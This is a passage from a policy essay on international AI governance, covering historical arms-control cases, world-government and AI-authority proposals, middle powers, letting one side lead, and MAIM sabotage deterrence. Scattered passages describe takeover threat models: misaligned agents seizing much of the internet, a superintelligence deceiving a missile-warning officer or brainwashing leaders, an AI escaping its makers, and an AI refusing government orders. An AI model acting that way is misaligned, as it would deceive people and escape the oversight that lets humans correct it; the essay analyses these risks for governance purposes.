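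The United States and the Soviet Union then developed nuclear weapons with no outside body overseeing how they stored or tested them. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949. By the time the two countries agreed in 1963 to test only underground, they had tested more than 400 bombs in the atmosphere, spreading fallout around the world.

Scholars differ on why the plan failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, blame growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. American tests of two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations didn't help. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it.

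Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is a serious problem for Amodei's proposal to slow down without giving up the American lead, at least when democratic governments try to extend that proposal to China. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to reach an agreement on AI until they too share an understanding of what would make both of them safer.

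People with radical proposals can also take some encouragement from the years after the Second World War. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a short period when the shock of the atomic bomb led influential people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. A frightening AI accident might create a similar opening, though it could close within a few years, as this one did.

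In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and its government owned them. American AI companies lead their Chinese competitors by months, and a similar agreement today would require giving up private property as well as national power. Control of uranium also gave the authority proposed in 1946 a physical way to enforce its rules. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do broad harm, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. Training a leading model fits that description today, but running a stolen or published copy fits it much less well.

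### Soviet biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

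In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away medical records. The government could hardly warn people living downwind without revealing a biological weapons programme it denied having. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the deaths had a military cause.

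Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were keeping up with an American one. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed this was a trick. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he shared this suspicion until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. Without inspections, the ban on biological weapons had failed to reassure either country, though only the Soviet Union was violating it.

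The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to limit AI by treaty. It stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much the same, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals find it harder to hold back the longer cheating can go unnoticed.

A secret AI project at the frontier would be harder to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. But cheating gave Moscow no decisive advantage, because the United States could still answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If a hidden superintelligence could overpower every other country's defences, discovering it after fifteen years, or even after one, would be too late.

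### What these cases can't settle

The INF Treaty is enough to refute the claim that rivals never cooperate on safety. The dismantling argument rests on a narrower claim, that great powers can't bind themselves *reliably*, and here the record is mixed. Inspection is the most natural explanation for why the INF Treaty worked and the biological weapons ban failed, since only the INF Treaty had inspectors. But the treaties also had different leaders behind them, covered different weapons and came at different stages of the Cold War, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of inspection from the effects of these other differences.

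The cases also provide little evidence about how governments would behave if a weapon might turn against its owner. A nuclear missile has no goals and doesn't get better at avoiding inspection. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. The system had made a mistake, whereas a superintelligence trying to start a war could give him much more convincing evidence and might know how he would check it.

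Critics of the nuclear comparison often mention other differences, such as the larger role of companies in AI and the many disagreements about its risks. Hatz replies that differences can make a comparison useful. If counting missiles worked because they were large and had only one use, that suggests an AI agreement would need a substitute for those features. This is a sensible way to draw ideas and questions from history, but it doesn't show how likely the United States and China are to cooperate.

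Surviving the Cold War is also weaker evidence of good management than it appears. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% each year, the two superpowers would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding it for forty years. If the yearly chance had been only 0.1%, they would have had a 96% chance. A very safe period would therefore have been only about twice as likely to pass without nuclear war as an extremely dangerous one.

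Rendall and colleagues think this run of good luck has made governments complacent, so that they act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever. They fear that apparent success in aligning AI could have the same effect. After a few years of well-behaved systems, governments might drop the precautions they would need for a more capable one.

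## Replacing, breaking up or overruling the great powers

If the United States and China can't reliably bind themselves, someone else would have to limit them. People who reach this conclusion may have any of four proposals in mind:

| Proposal | What happens to the great powers | Who controls advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A world state | They become provinces | The world government |
| An international AI authority | They survive, but without advanced AI of their own | The authority |
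| Breaking up the powers | Each splits into smaller states | The successor states |
| Divided power | They survive, but no leader or agency can act alone | Many holders who can block one another |

These proposals can conflict. A world state would replace almost two hundred governments with one, while breaking up the great powers would add more.

### The case for a common authority

*Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (Tinnirello, 2019) applies the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of why great powers compete to AI. In this theory, no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. Each state has some ability to attack, and none can be sure what the others will want in ten years. A state that wants to survive therefore tries to become much stronger than its rivals, even if it would rather be left alone.

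On this theory, superintelligence is extremely tempting to states because it might make one of them permanently stronger than all the others. Tinnirello quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all humanity". A government might sincerely agree and still build AI that serves only itself, because it can't know whether its rival will follow the principle. Better leaders wouldn't solve this, since they would face the same uncertainty.

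Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, calls offensive realism a major advance but finds it too pessimistic. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism*, criticises such theories for treating each state as a single actor and ignoring what happens inside it. The lack of a higher authority doesn't make every neighbour dangerous, since Finland and Sweden keep the peace without a world government. The United States and China are unlikely to become that friendly within a few years, but their distrust has causes that politics can change.

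*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would happen if someone invented a weapon that let whoever struck first destroy a rival without suffering retaliation. Every state that had the weapon would be under pressure to use it, although all would be better off if nobody did. Bostrom thinks such a weapon could come from AI, among other fields. Better policing inside each country wouldn't help, because the states themselves would be the danger.

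Global governance would help if it were strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat or refuse to join. It could ban the weapon and send inspectors anywhere. Bostrom doubts that states would do this without such an authority. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

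The authority Bostrom describes would have to prevent only the worst disasters and could leave states to disagree about everything else. He says almost nothing about its downsides and doesn't judge whether its benefits outweigh them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

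### Would states really seize or sabotage a project?

Some people hope a responsible company can bypass the great powers by building superintelligence first and using it to set up a better world order. Amadori argued in July 2026 that this can't work because governments would seize or sabotage the project before it succeeded. Even a democratic government would probably treat the takeover as a national emergency, which would put the military and the executive in charge and weaken democratic oversight.

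Amadori expects sabotage to go well beyond computer viruses. A power that thought it was losing might attack its rival's electrical grid, back a coup or invade, because it would see defeat as no better than the destruction of its cities. He is very confident of this, but the evidence is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

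Amadori could answer that nobody expected a Chinese bomb to let China rule the world. His prediction is plausible for a government that is sure it is about to lose and that losing would be its end. But governments have poor information about each other's AI, and a government that doubts either point has good reasons not to start a war with a nuclear power. The claim about takeovers at home also goes beyond what has happened so far. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic and delayed some models, but it did not take over a lab.

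If Amadori is right, the same pressures threaten any attempt to replace a great power, because that power's government would see it as an attack.

### Whether a world government could become a permanent tyranny

According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of the world. The first power would end the race, but it would also make a bad world government very hard to remove.

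People who live under a tyranny today can sometimes flee abroad or get help from foreign governments, and they can see that other countries do better. They could do none of this under a tyrannical world state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls such a world order a "single point of failure", because a group that captured it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. A world government with obedient AI would also need much less cooperation from officials and soldiers.

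The risk of creating a world government depends heavily on how long it lasts. If, for illustration, it had a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of this happening would be about 10% over twenty years, 39% over a century and 63% over two centuries. Accepting a temporary world government might be reasonable if it avoided a large risk of extinction, but accepting a permanent one might not be.

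A time limit on a world government is hard to enforce, though. Someone would have to be strong enough to make the government step down, and anyone that strong could also defy it during its term. The more reliably the government can stop secret AI projects, the harder it is to remove.

Surveillance adds to the danger of tyranny. An authority can watch data centres while training the best AI takes enormous ones, but it would have to watch people if better methods eventually let them build superintelligence on ordinary computers. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that the more AI spreads early on, the more invasive and less effective enforcement becomes. An authority that acted early could therefore be much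 less oppressive.

Even a benevolent world state would have to solve the technical problem of alignment and choose whose goals its AI should serve. If each person had one vote, Americans would have about 4% of the votes and Chinese citizens about 17%. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

### An authority for AI alone

A more modest plan would leave states in place but let only one international body build advanced AI. The Baruch Plan proposed a similar monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a milder version, in which states limit the computing power used for AI and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the limit.

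A body with sole control of AI development could take as long as it needed for alignment, provided nobody else was building in secret. Bostrom suggests that a global authority could keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a system more capable than anything that anyone breaking the ban could build. But the government of the country hosting the computers could send soldiers to seize them. Engineers could reduce this risk by dividing the model among sites in several countries so that no single site could run it, although any host could still stop the project.

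If the authority had an AI that could overpower any state, its governing board would be a singleton, whatever its legal title. If it had only inspectors, it would depend on states to punish violations, and the strongest states would be the hardest to punish.

Creating such a body also requires the consent of the powers it would control. An amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it, including the United States and China. Governments could write a new treaty outside the UN, but nobody could make those two powers join. The authority would therefore have to begin with a binding agreement between great powers, which is a problem for anyone who wants an authority because they think such agreements are impossible. Powers that trusted each other enough to give up advanced AI permanently could probably also agree to something less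 drastic.

### A universal peace treaty

*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) proposes a treaty aimed at ending war between states while leaving the states in place. Members would promise not to declare or wage war on one another, and would take complaints to the UN. An optional protocol would commit them to ending civil wars through negotiation. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence. Carayannis and Draper suggest that the peace treaty take effect once 40 countries have ratified it, so neither the United States nor China could block it by staying out.

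Carayannis and Draper think technical safeguards will fail without peace because politicians will interfere with them. Suppose engineers trained an AI to do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A president or party leader could order them to replace that aim with the nation's own goals. They add that a hasty change might confuse the AI about whose instructions to trust and make it hostile to its programmers.

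One objection is that states would sign the treaty and break it when it suited them. Carayannis and Draper respond by citing the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, whose research in declassified records shows that Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly out of self-interest and partly to look like civilised countries. This is good evidence that governments care about their reputation. But the Conventions regulate how states treat people in war, and accepting those limits is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon that might decide who rules the world. A government that expected to rule the world with that weapon would have little reason to fear disapproval.

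Enforcement is also weak, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) concedes that the plan can't cope with non-state actors.

Carayannis and Draper also hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, and would hold back from war even if a government ordered it to fight. This might work for an AI that cared about people in general. But engineers would first have to make it care, which is most of the alignment problem, and an AI that didn't care could ignore the treaty.

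### Who could break up a nuclear power

The Allies occupied Germany and Japan in 1945 and replaced their governments, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody has broken up a nuclear power by force. The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads and China has at least 600, and a government facing destruction would have little reason not to use them.

Even a serious campaign to break up a great power could make a race more likely. In a trust dilemma, a government that expects defeat to mean the end of its country needs much more trust in its rival before it will hold back.

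If a power broke up anyway, its successors wouldn't necessarily race less, because more competitors usually mean more risk. In the 2013 race model, with no information about capabilities, going from two competitors to five leaves the risk unchanged only if hostility falls by 60%. But new states that have just divided an army and a currency and drawn new borders may well become more hostile.

Breaking up a great power would help if its successors were too small to build superintelligence, but they might not stay too small. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI halved every year, and a country's computers were divided equally among eight successors, each successor could do in three years what the whole country can do now. Two or three successors that pooled their computers could do it sooner.

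### What happened when the Soviet Union dissolved

The Soviet Union is the only nuclear superpower that has broken up, and no foreign government dismantled it. In December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve it, after a failed coup in August had badly weakened the central government. President George H. W. Bush had warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" that summer. American officials worried about what would happen to the nuclear weapons.

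The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Troops had taken all the shorter-range ones to Russia by May 1992, but long-range warheads remained in three other new states:

| New state | Long-range warheads in 1991 | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | November 1996 |

Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have found a way around them, but it was very short of money and would have struggled to maintain the weapons without Russian help. After two years of bargaining, it agreed in January 1994 to give them up in return for reactor fuel, financial help and security assurances. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest to respect its borders. Russia seized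 Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The loose material was in some ways harder to secure than the warheads. The Soviet Union had left hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium at dozens of sites, and had relied more on guards and fear of the secret police than on careful records. In 1992 an engineer near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by taking amounts too small for the plant's accounting system to detect. The next year a naval officer got into a storage site near Murmansk and took fuel containing 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. The police recovered the material in both cases, but other thieves may have escaped detection.

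Weapons scientists often went months without pay. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories shot himself in 1996, when he could no longer pay his staff.

In November 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded the US Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure railway cars, storage containers, fences and alarms, and for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines. Over about two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. In 1994 an American team packed up about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at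 a factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia also set up a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and found that a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go.

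This is an encouraging example of former enemies working together, but weak support for breaking up great powers. It went fairly well because the new states sent the most dangerous weapons to Russia instead of dividing them among themselves. Russia also took over the Soviet seat on the Security Council and remained a nuclear great power. Future successor states would know what later happened to Ukraine and might refuse to hand over their AI in return for a promise.

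AI would also be harder to collect than warheads. A successor state could hand over an AI model and secretly keep a copy, which Ukraine could not do with its warheads. Chips are more like warheads because inspectors can count them, and large numbers are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity. An AI version of Nunn-Lugar would therefore do best to concentrate on chips and people. It would also need funding from a rich, stable government, which would have to be another country's if both the United States and China had broken up.

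Time is another problem. Removing the warheads from the new states took almost five years, even with Russian cooperation and American money. Building shared institutions usually takes longer. Six European countries agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, but the European Union wasn't established until 1993. Bostrom warns that protection might have to be in place very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. Amodei fears that a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would leave no time to build a new world order. A slower path to superintelligence would leave more time, but governments would probably also feel less urgency.

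### Dividing power instead of moving it

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024), in *Bounding Superpowers*, treat the control of superintelligence as a problem of public safety and republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues cite them among writers who argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Deudney's earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), sets out the republican theory. He argues that people are unsafe both when no authority restrains the powerful and when one authority has all the power. A world state would solve the first problem but make the second worse. The republican answer is to tie the holders of power together so that each can stop the others and none can rule alone.

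Deudney's main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other or conduct their own foreign policy, but kept their militias and much of their self-government. The central government had a small army, and its branches could block one another. This arrangement kept the states mostly at peace for about seventy years without an all-powerful ruler. Then the conflict over slavery led to a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Mutual restraint can work among well-armed governments, but may fail when they disagree deeply enough.

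Two works apply similar ideas within one country. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, wants control of frontier AI shared between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, so it should rely on many centres of power. The essay accepts limits on spreading power, since nobody should give strangers AI that helps make a pathogen.

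Dividing power is the best of the four answers to the worry that an AI aligned to one government could be turned against everyone else. It might also calm a race a little, because losing to a country whose leader can't act alone is less frightening than losing to a dictator. But it doesn't reduce the number of rivals, and a government with divided power may still vote to race.

It is also much harder to apply to China. According to the *Bulletin* essay, an authoritarian rival can't copy this kind of pluralism without losing control. Chinese leaders would therefore see a demand for independent courts and agencies as a demand to change their political system. Limits *between* the powers, such as inspectors at each other's data centres, are less demanding because they don't require either country to change how it governs itself.

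### What middle powers could do

Middle powers are countries such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, which can't match the United States or China but have things both need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment.

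The Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, partly because of American pressure. Imposing similar restrictions on the United States would be much harder, because ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. An embargo would also leave the leaders in AI with the chips they already had. If half of AI progress comes from more chips and half from better methods, even a complete embargo would only halve the pace.

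Bargaining is more realistic than an embargo. Middle powers could make their supplies and diplomatic support depend on access to frontier AI, or on outside inspection of the largest data centres. Their threat to withhold support would be more believable if they had another possible partner, but in practice that means China, and turning to China would alarm Washington. They should also bargain early, since a leader far enough ahead would no longer need them.

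Other countries could go further and ask the United States to train its most powerful AI to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. But a later president could have it retrained. To make the promise reliable, the United States would have to give up the ability to overrule the AI, deliberately ending human control of it.

Middle powers can also write treaties without the two leaders. Canada and other countries did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. It took effect after 40 ratifications, the same number Carayannis and Draper propose. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A middle-power ban on military AI could lose members in the same way.

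*Global, selective, or both?* (2026) argues that only global agreements are useful against arms races, because if even one country starts building AI weapons, the others have a reason to follow. That seems right for cheap drones, but it is too strong for superintelligence as long as only a few countries can afford to try to build it, since an agreement among those few would cover most of the danger.

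Middle powers may be most useful for inspections, because the United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors. The Korean armistice is a precedent. Swiss, Swedish, Polish and Czechoslovak officers began supervising it in 1953, but their inspections of ports and airfields ended in 1956, after the American-led command accused the two communist delegations of obstructing the work. For AI, both governments would have to accept every inspecting country as neutral. The inspectors would also have to know enough about frontier AI to recognise a dangerous project, but most people with that knowledge work for American and Chinese companies.

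## Letting one side win first

Replacing or overruling the great powers would require either their consent or a war. A more popular idea, at least in the United States, is to let one power or alliance get well ahead and then use its lead to be careful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for letting one side win first in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to start automating AI research within a few years and to fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. The leading country would then have weapons that no country without such AI could resist. He thought a close race was the worst way to reach that point, because neither side could risk stopping to fix a problem. A two-year lead would leave time for safety work that a two-month lead would not. He therefore wanted the US government to take charge of AI development, guard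 it closely and, once it was clearly winning, offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies lead in AI together. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and refuse to use AI to repress their own people. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he wants democracies to be able to contain and outcompete any regimes that stay out. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

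In June Amodei wanted democracies to extend their lead. When he called for pacing in September, he still wanted to keep the American lead, but he now saw it partly as time that could be used to go slower.

For either plan to work, the lead must be long enough, the leader must use it to make AI safe, and the rival must not steal the leader's technology or attack. The winner must then use its power well.

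### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops improving its AI to work on safety. If the rival carries on as before, it draws level after six months, so the leader can pause for six months at most. Theft and a faster rival shorten that time:

| What the rival does | Longest the leader can pause |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 months |
| Works 50% faster | 4 months |
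| Steals research worth three months | 3 months |
| Steals it and works 50% faster | 2 months |

If the leader uses its entire six-month lead to make one model safe, it has no lead left when the next model turns out to be dangerous.

A six-month lead is realistic. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China was about six months behind between 2022 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to keep reaching milestones at nearly the same time.

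The best answer to this arithmetic is that automated research would let the leader do much more each month. Suppose AI speeds up research tenfold, and the leader reaches that point six months before its rival. Its lead is still only six months, but in that time its AI could do five years' worth of safety research at the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner was counting on something like this. The plan works only if safety research speeds up as much as everything else, and the parts that need human checking probably won't. The leader would also be relying on AI whose own alignment was still in question.

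Even a long lead doesn't help if the leader won't use it to make AI safer. The compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in June would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A company whose model failed would have to use some of its lead on safety, but the government could block only deployment, so the company might continue training stronger models while it waited. Uncertainty about the length of the lead also makes a government reluctant to use it. If officials think the lead is six months but can't rule out two months, even a three-month pause will look risky.

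Theft could end the lead overnight. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But China would also need chips to run the model, and Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it might have too little computing power to compete even with the same model. This is a good argument for Amodei's chip controls, although they only limit how much China can do with a stolen model.

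Stopping theft may also make an attack more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and put it to better use, in which case bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive. If American security prevented copying, China would lose its most peaceful way of keeping up.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

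A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all others. Delaney distinguishes this from an overwhelming advantage, which would let the holder dominate them while suffering almost no harm itself. A country that could defeat China but would lose several cities doing so has a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how a small lead might become decisive. The first country to start an intelligence recursion, their term for AI doing AI research without people, could pull far ahead within months. Its superhuman AI engineers might then invent missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about this speed of invention than about any particular weapon.

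In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest argument against this view. He points out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite having a tiny economy compared with its opponents'. A country with superintelligence would still be in danger from a nuclear-armed rival unless it could destroy all the rival's weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from getting through, and Fearon doubts that AI could make either possible.

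A surprise attack would need thousands of things to go right at once. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is about 37%. If better AI raises the chance for each weapon to 99.9%, at least one still has about a 10% chance of surviving.

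Defence would be at least as hard. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and Fearon notes that bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders, so a desperate country might hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A country could protect its command systems by cutting them off from outside networks and sending orders using codes printed on paper.

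Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that an AI could work out a plan certain to win, since intelligence can't make up for information that nobody has collected. His assumption that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others is more questionable, because a superintelligence would look for one weakness that disabled them all, perhaps in the command system or among the people who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks this is fanciful. He adds that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

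His countermeasures also take time, and some are frightening. Two countries that had each hidden bombs in the other's cities would be deterred in a way, but an accident or a theft could kill many people. He also doesn't address loss of control. Threats to its makers' cities might not deter an AI that had escaped them.

If Fearon is right, a country that comes second in AI can still protect its most important interests, so it has little reason to race recklessly or start a war. But this is a problem for winning first, because the leader couldn't safely force a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI project, and its lead would end when the rival caught up. If Fearon is wrong and coming first would give a decisive advantage, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader gets it. Winning first works best if the remaining alignment work takes only a few months, or if the rival doesn't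 see the danger in time.

China might not see superintelligence coming, since Delaney observes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to it. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, because a mistaken belief about AI could be enough to start a war. AI companies have good reason to ignore this advice, since bold claims attract investors. Amodei may sincerely believe his comparison with medieval swordsmen, but a Chinese general could read it as a warning.

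### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a rival to sabotage the leader's superintelligence project before completion, because the rival is in danger whether the leader loses control of the system or keeps it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that if every power expects such sabotage, none will try to dominate the others. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

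The attacks would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI.

In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM it threatens to attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel was only meant to help explain the idea. They say that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison, and that MAIM has to last only until states can build something more stable. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the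 United States and China both have them.

#### Seeing the rival's progress

A state can't stop a dangerous project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide one by spreading the work over many sites or putting it underground, and that outsiders would struggle to judge even a visible project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat.

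Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on AI laboratories, and that most laboratories have remarkably poor security. That is probably true for now, but it means MAIM depends on the same poor security that could make the leader lose its lead. A government that protects its models from theft also makes it harder for its rival to see that they are harmless. Delaney therefore lists stopping short of the very highest level of security as one policy that supporters of MAIM might want.

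#### Knowing where the line is

Each side must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach any such line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Amodei wrote in June that models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so full automation may arrive gradually, with no obvious start.

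Abecassis thinks the larger problem is that this line comes so late. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few weeks, a rival might have no time to respond. He would rather draw a line around chip production or the amount of computing power in one place, which states could monitor more easily, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts give a rival months or years to respond. They add that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how severe it would have to be.

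The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect. People who shut down another country's electricity grid know they are attacking it, but a company training its next model may think it is doing ordinary business, and its government may think so too.

#### An attack that works

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI developers can also return to a saved copy of a model if somebody corrupts its training. Abecassis has taken part in simulations where the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. In all of them so far, both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of necessary targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

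Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. A powerful state could also cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. Delaney describes what may be the attack most certain to work, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. It is also one of the most likely to start a nuclear war.

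Even sabotage that usually works might not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage is about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and the project costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. The state does better by trying unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If the attacker also does 50 of damage to other targets whenever it stops the project, sabotage only has to work more than 60% of the time to deter the state. Abecassis similarly argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, states will have to threaten wider harm, which is more dangerous.

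Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. If it pushes ahead anyway, its rivals learn how determined it is. This argument is reasonable, and slower progress could leave more time for safety research. But it is weaker than the claim that no power would dare to bid for dominance. Laboratories under attack would also probably become more secretive.

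#### Keeping an attack small

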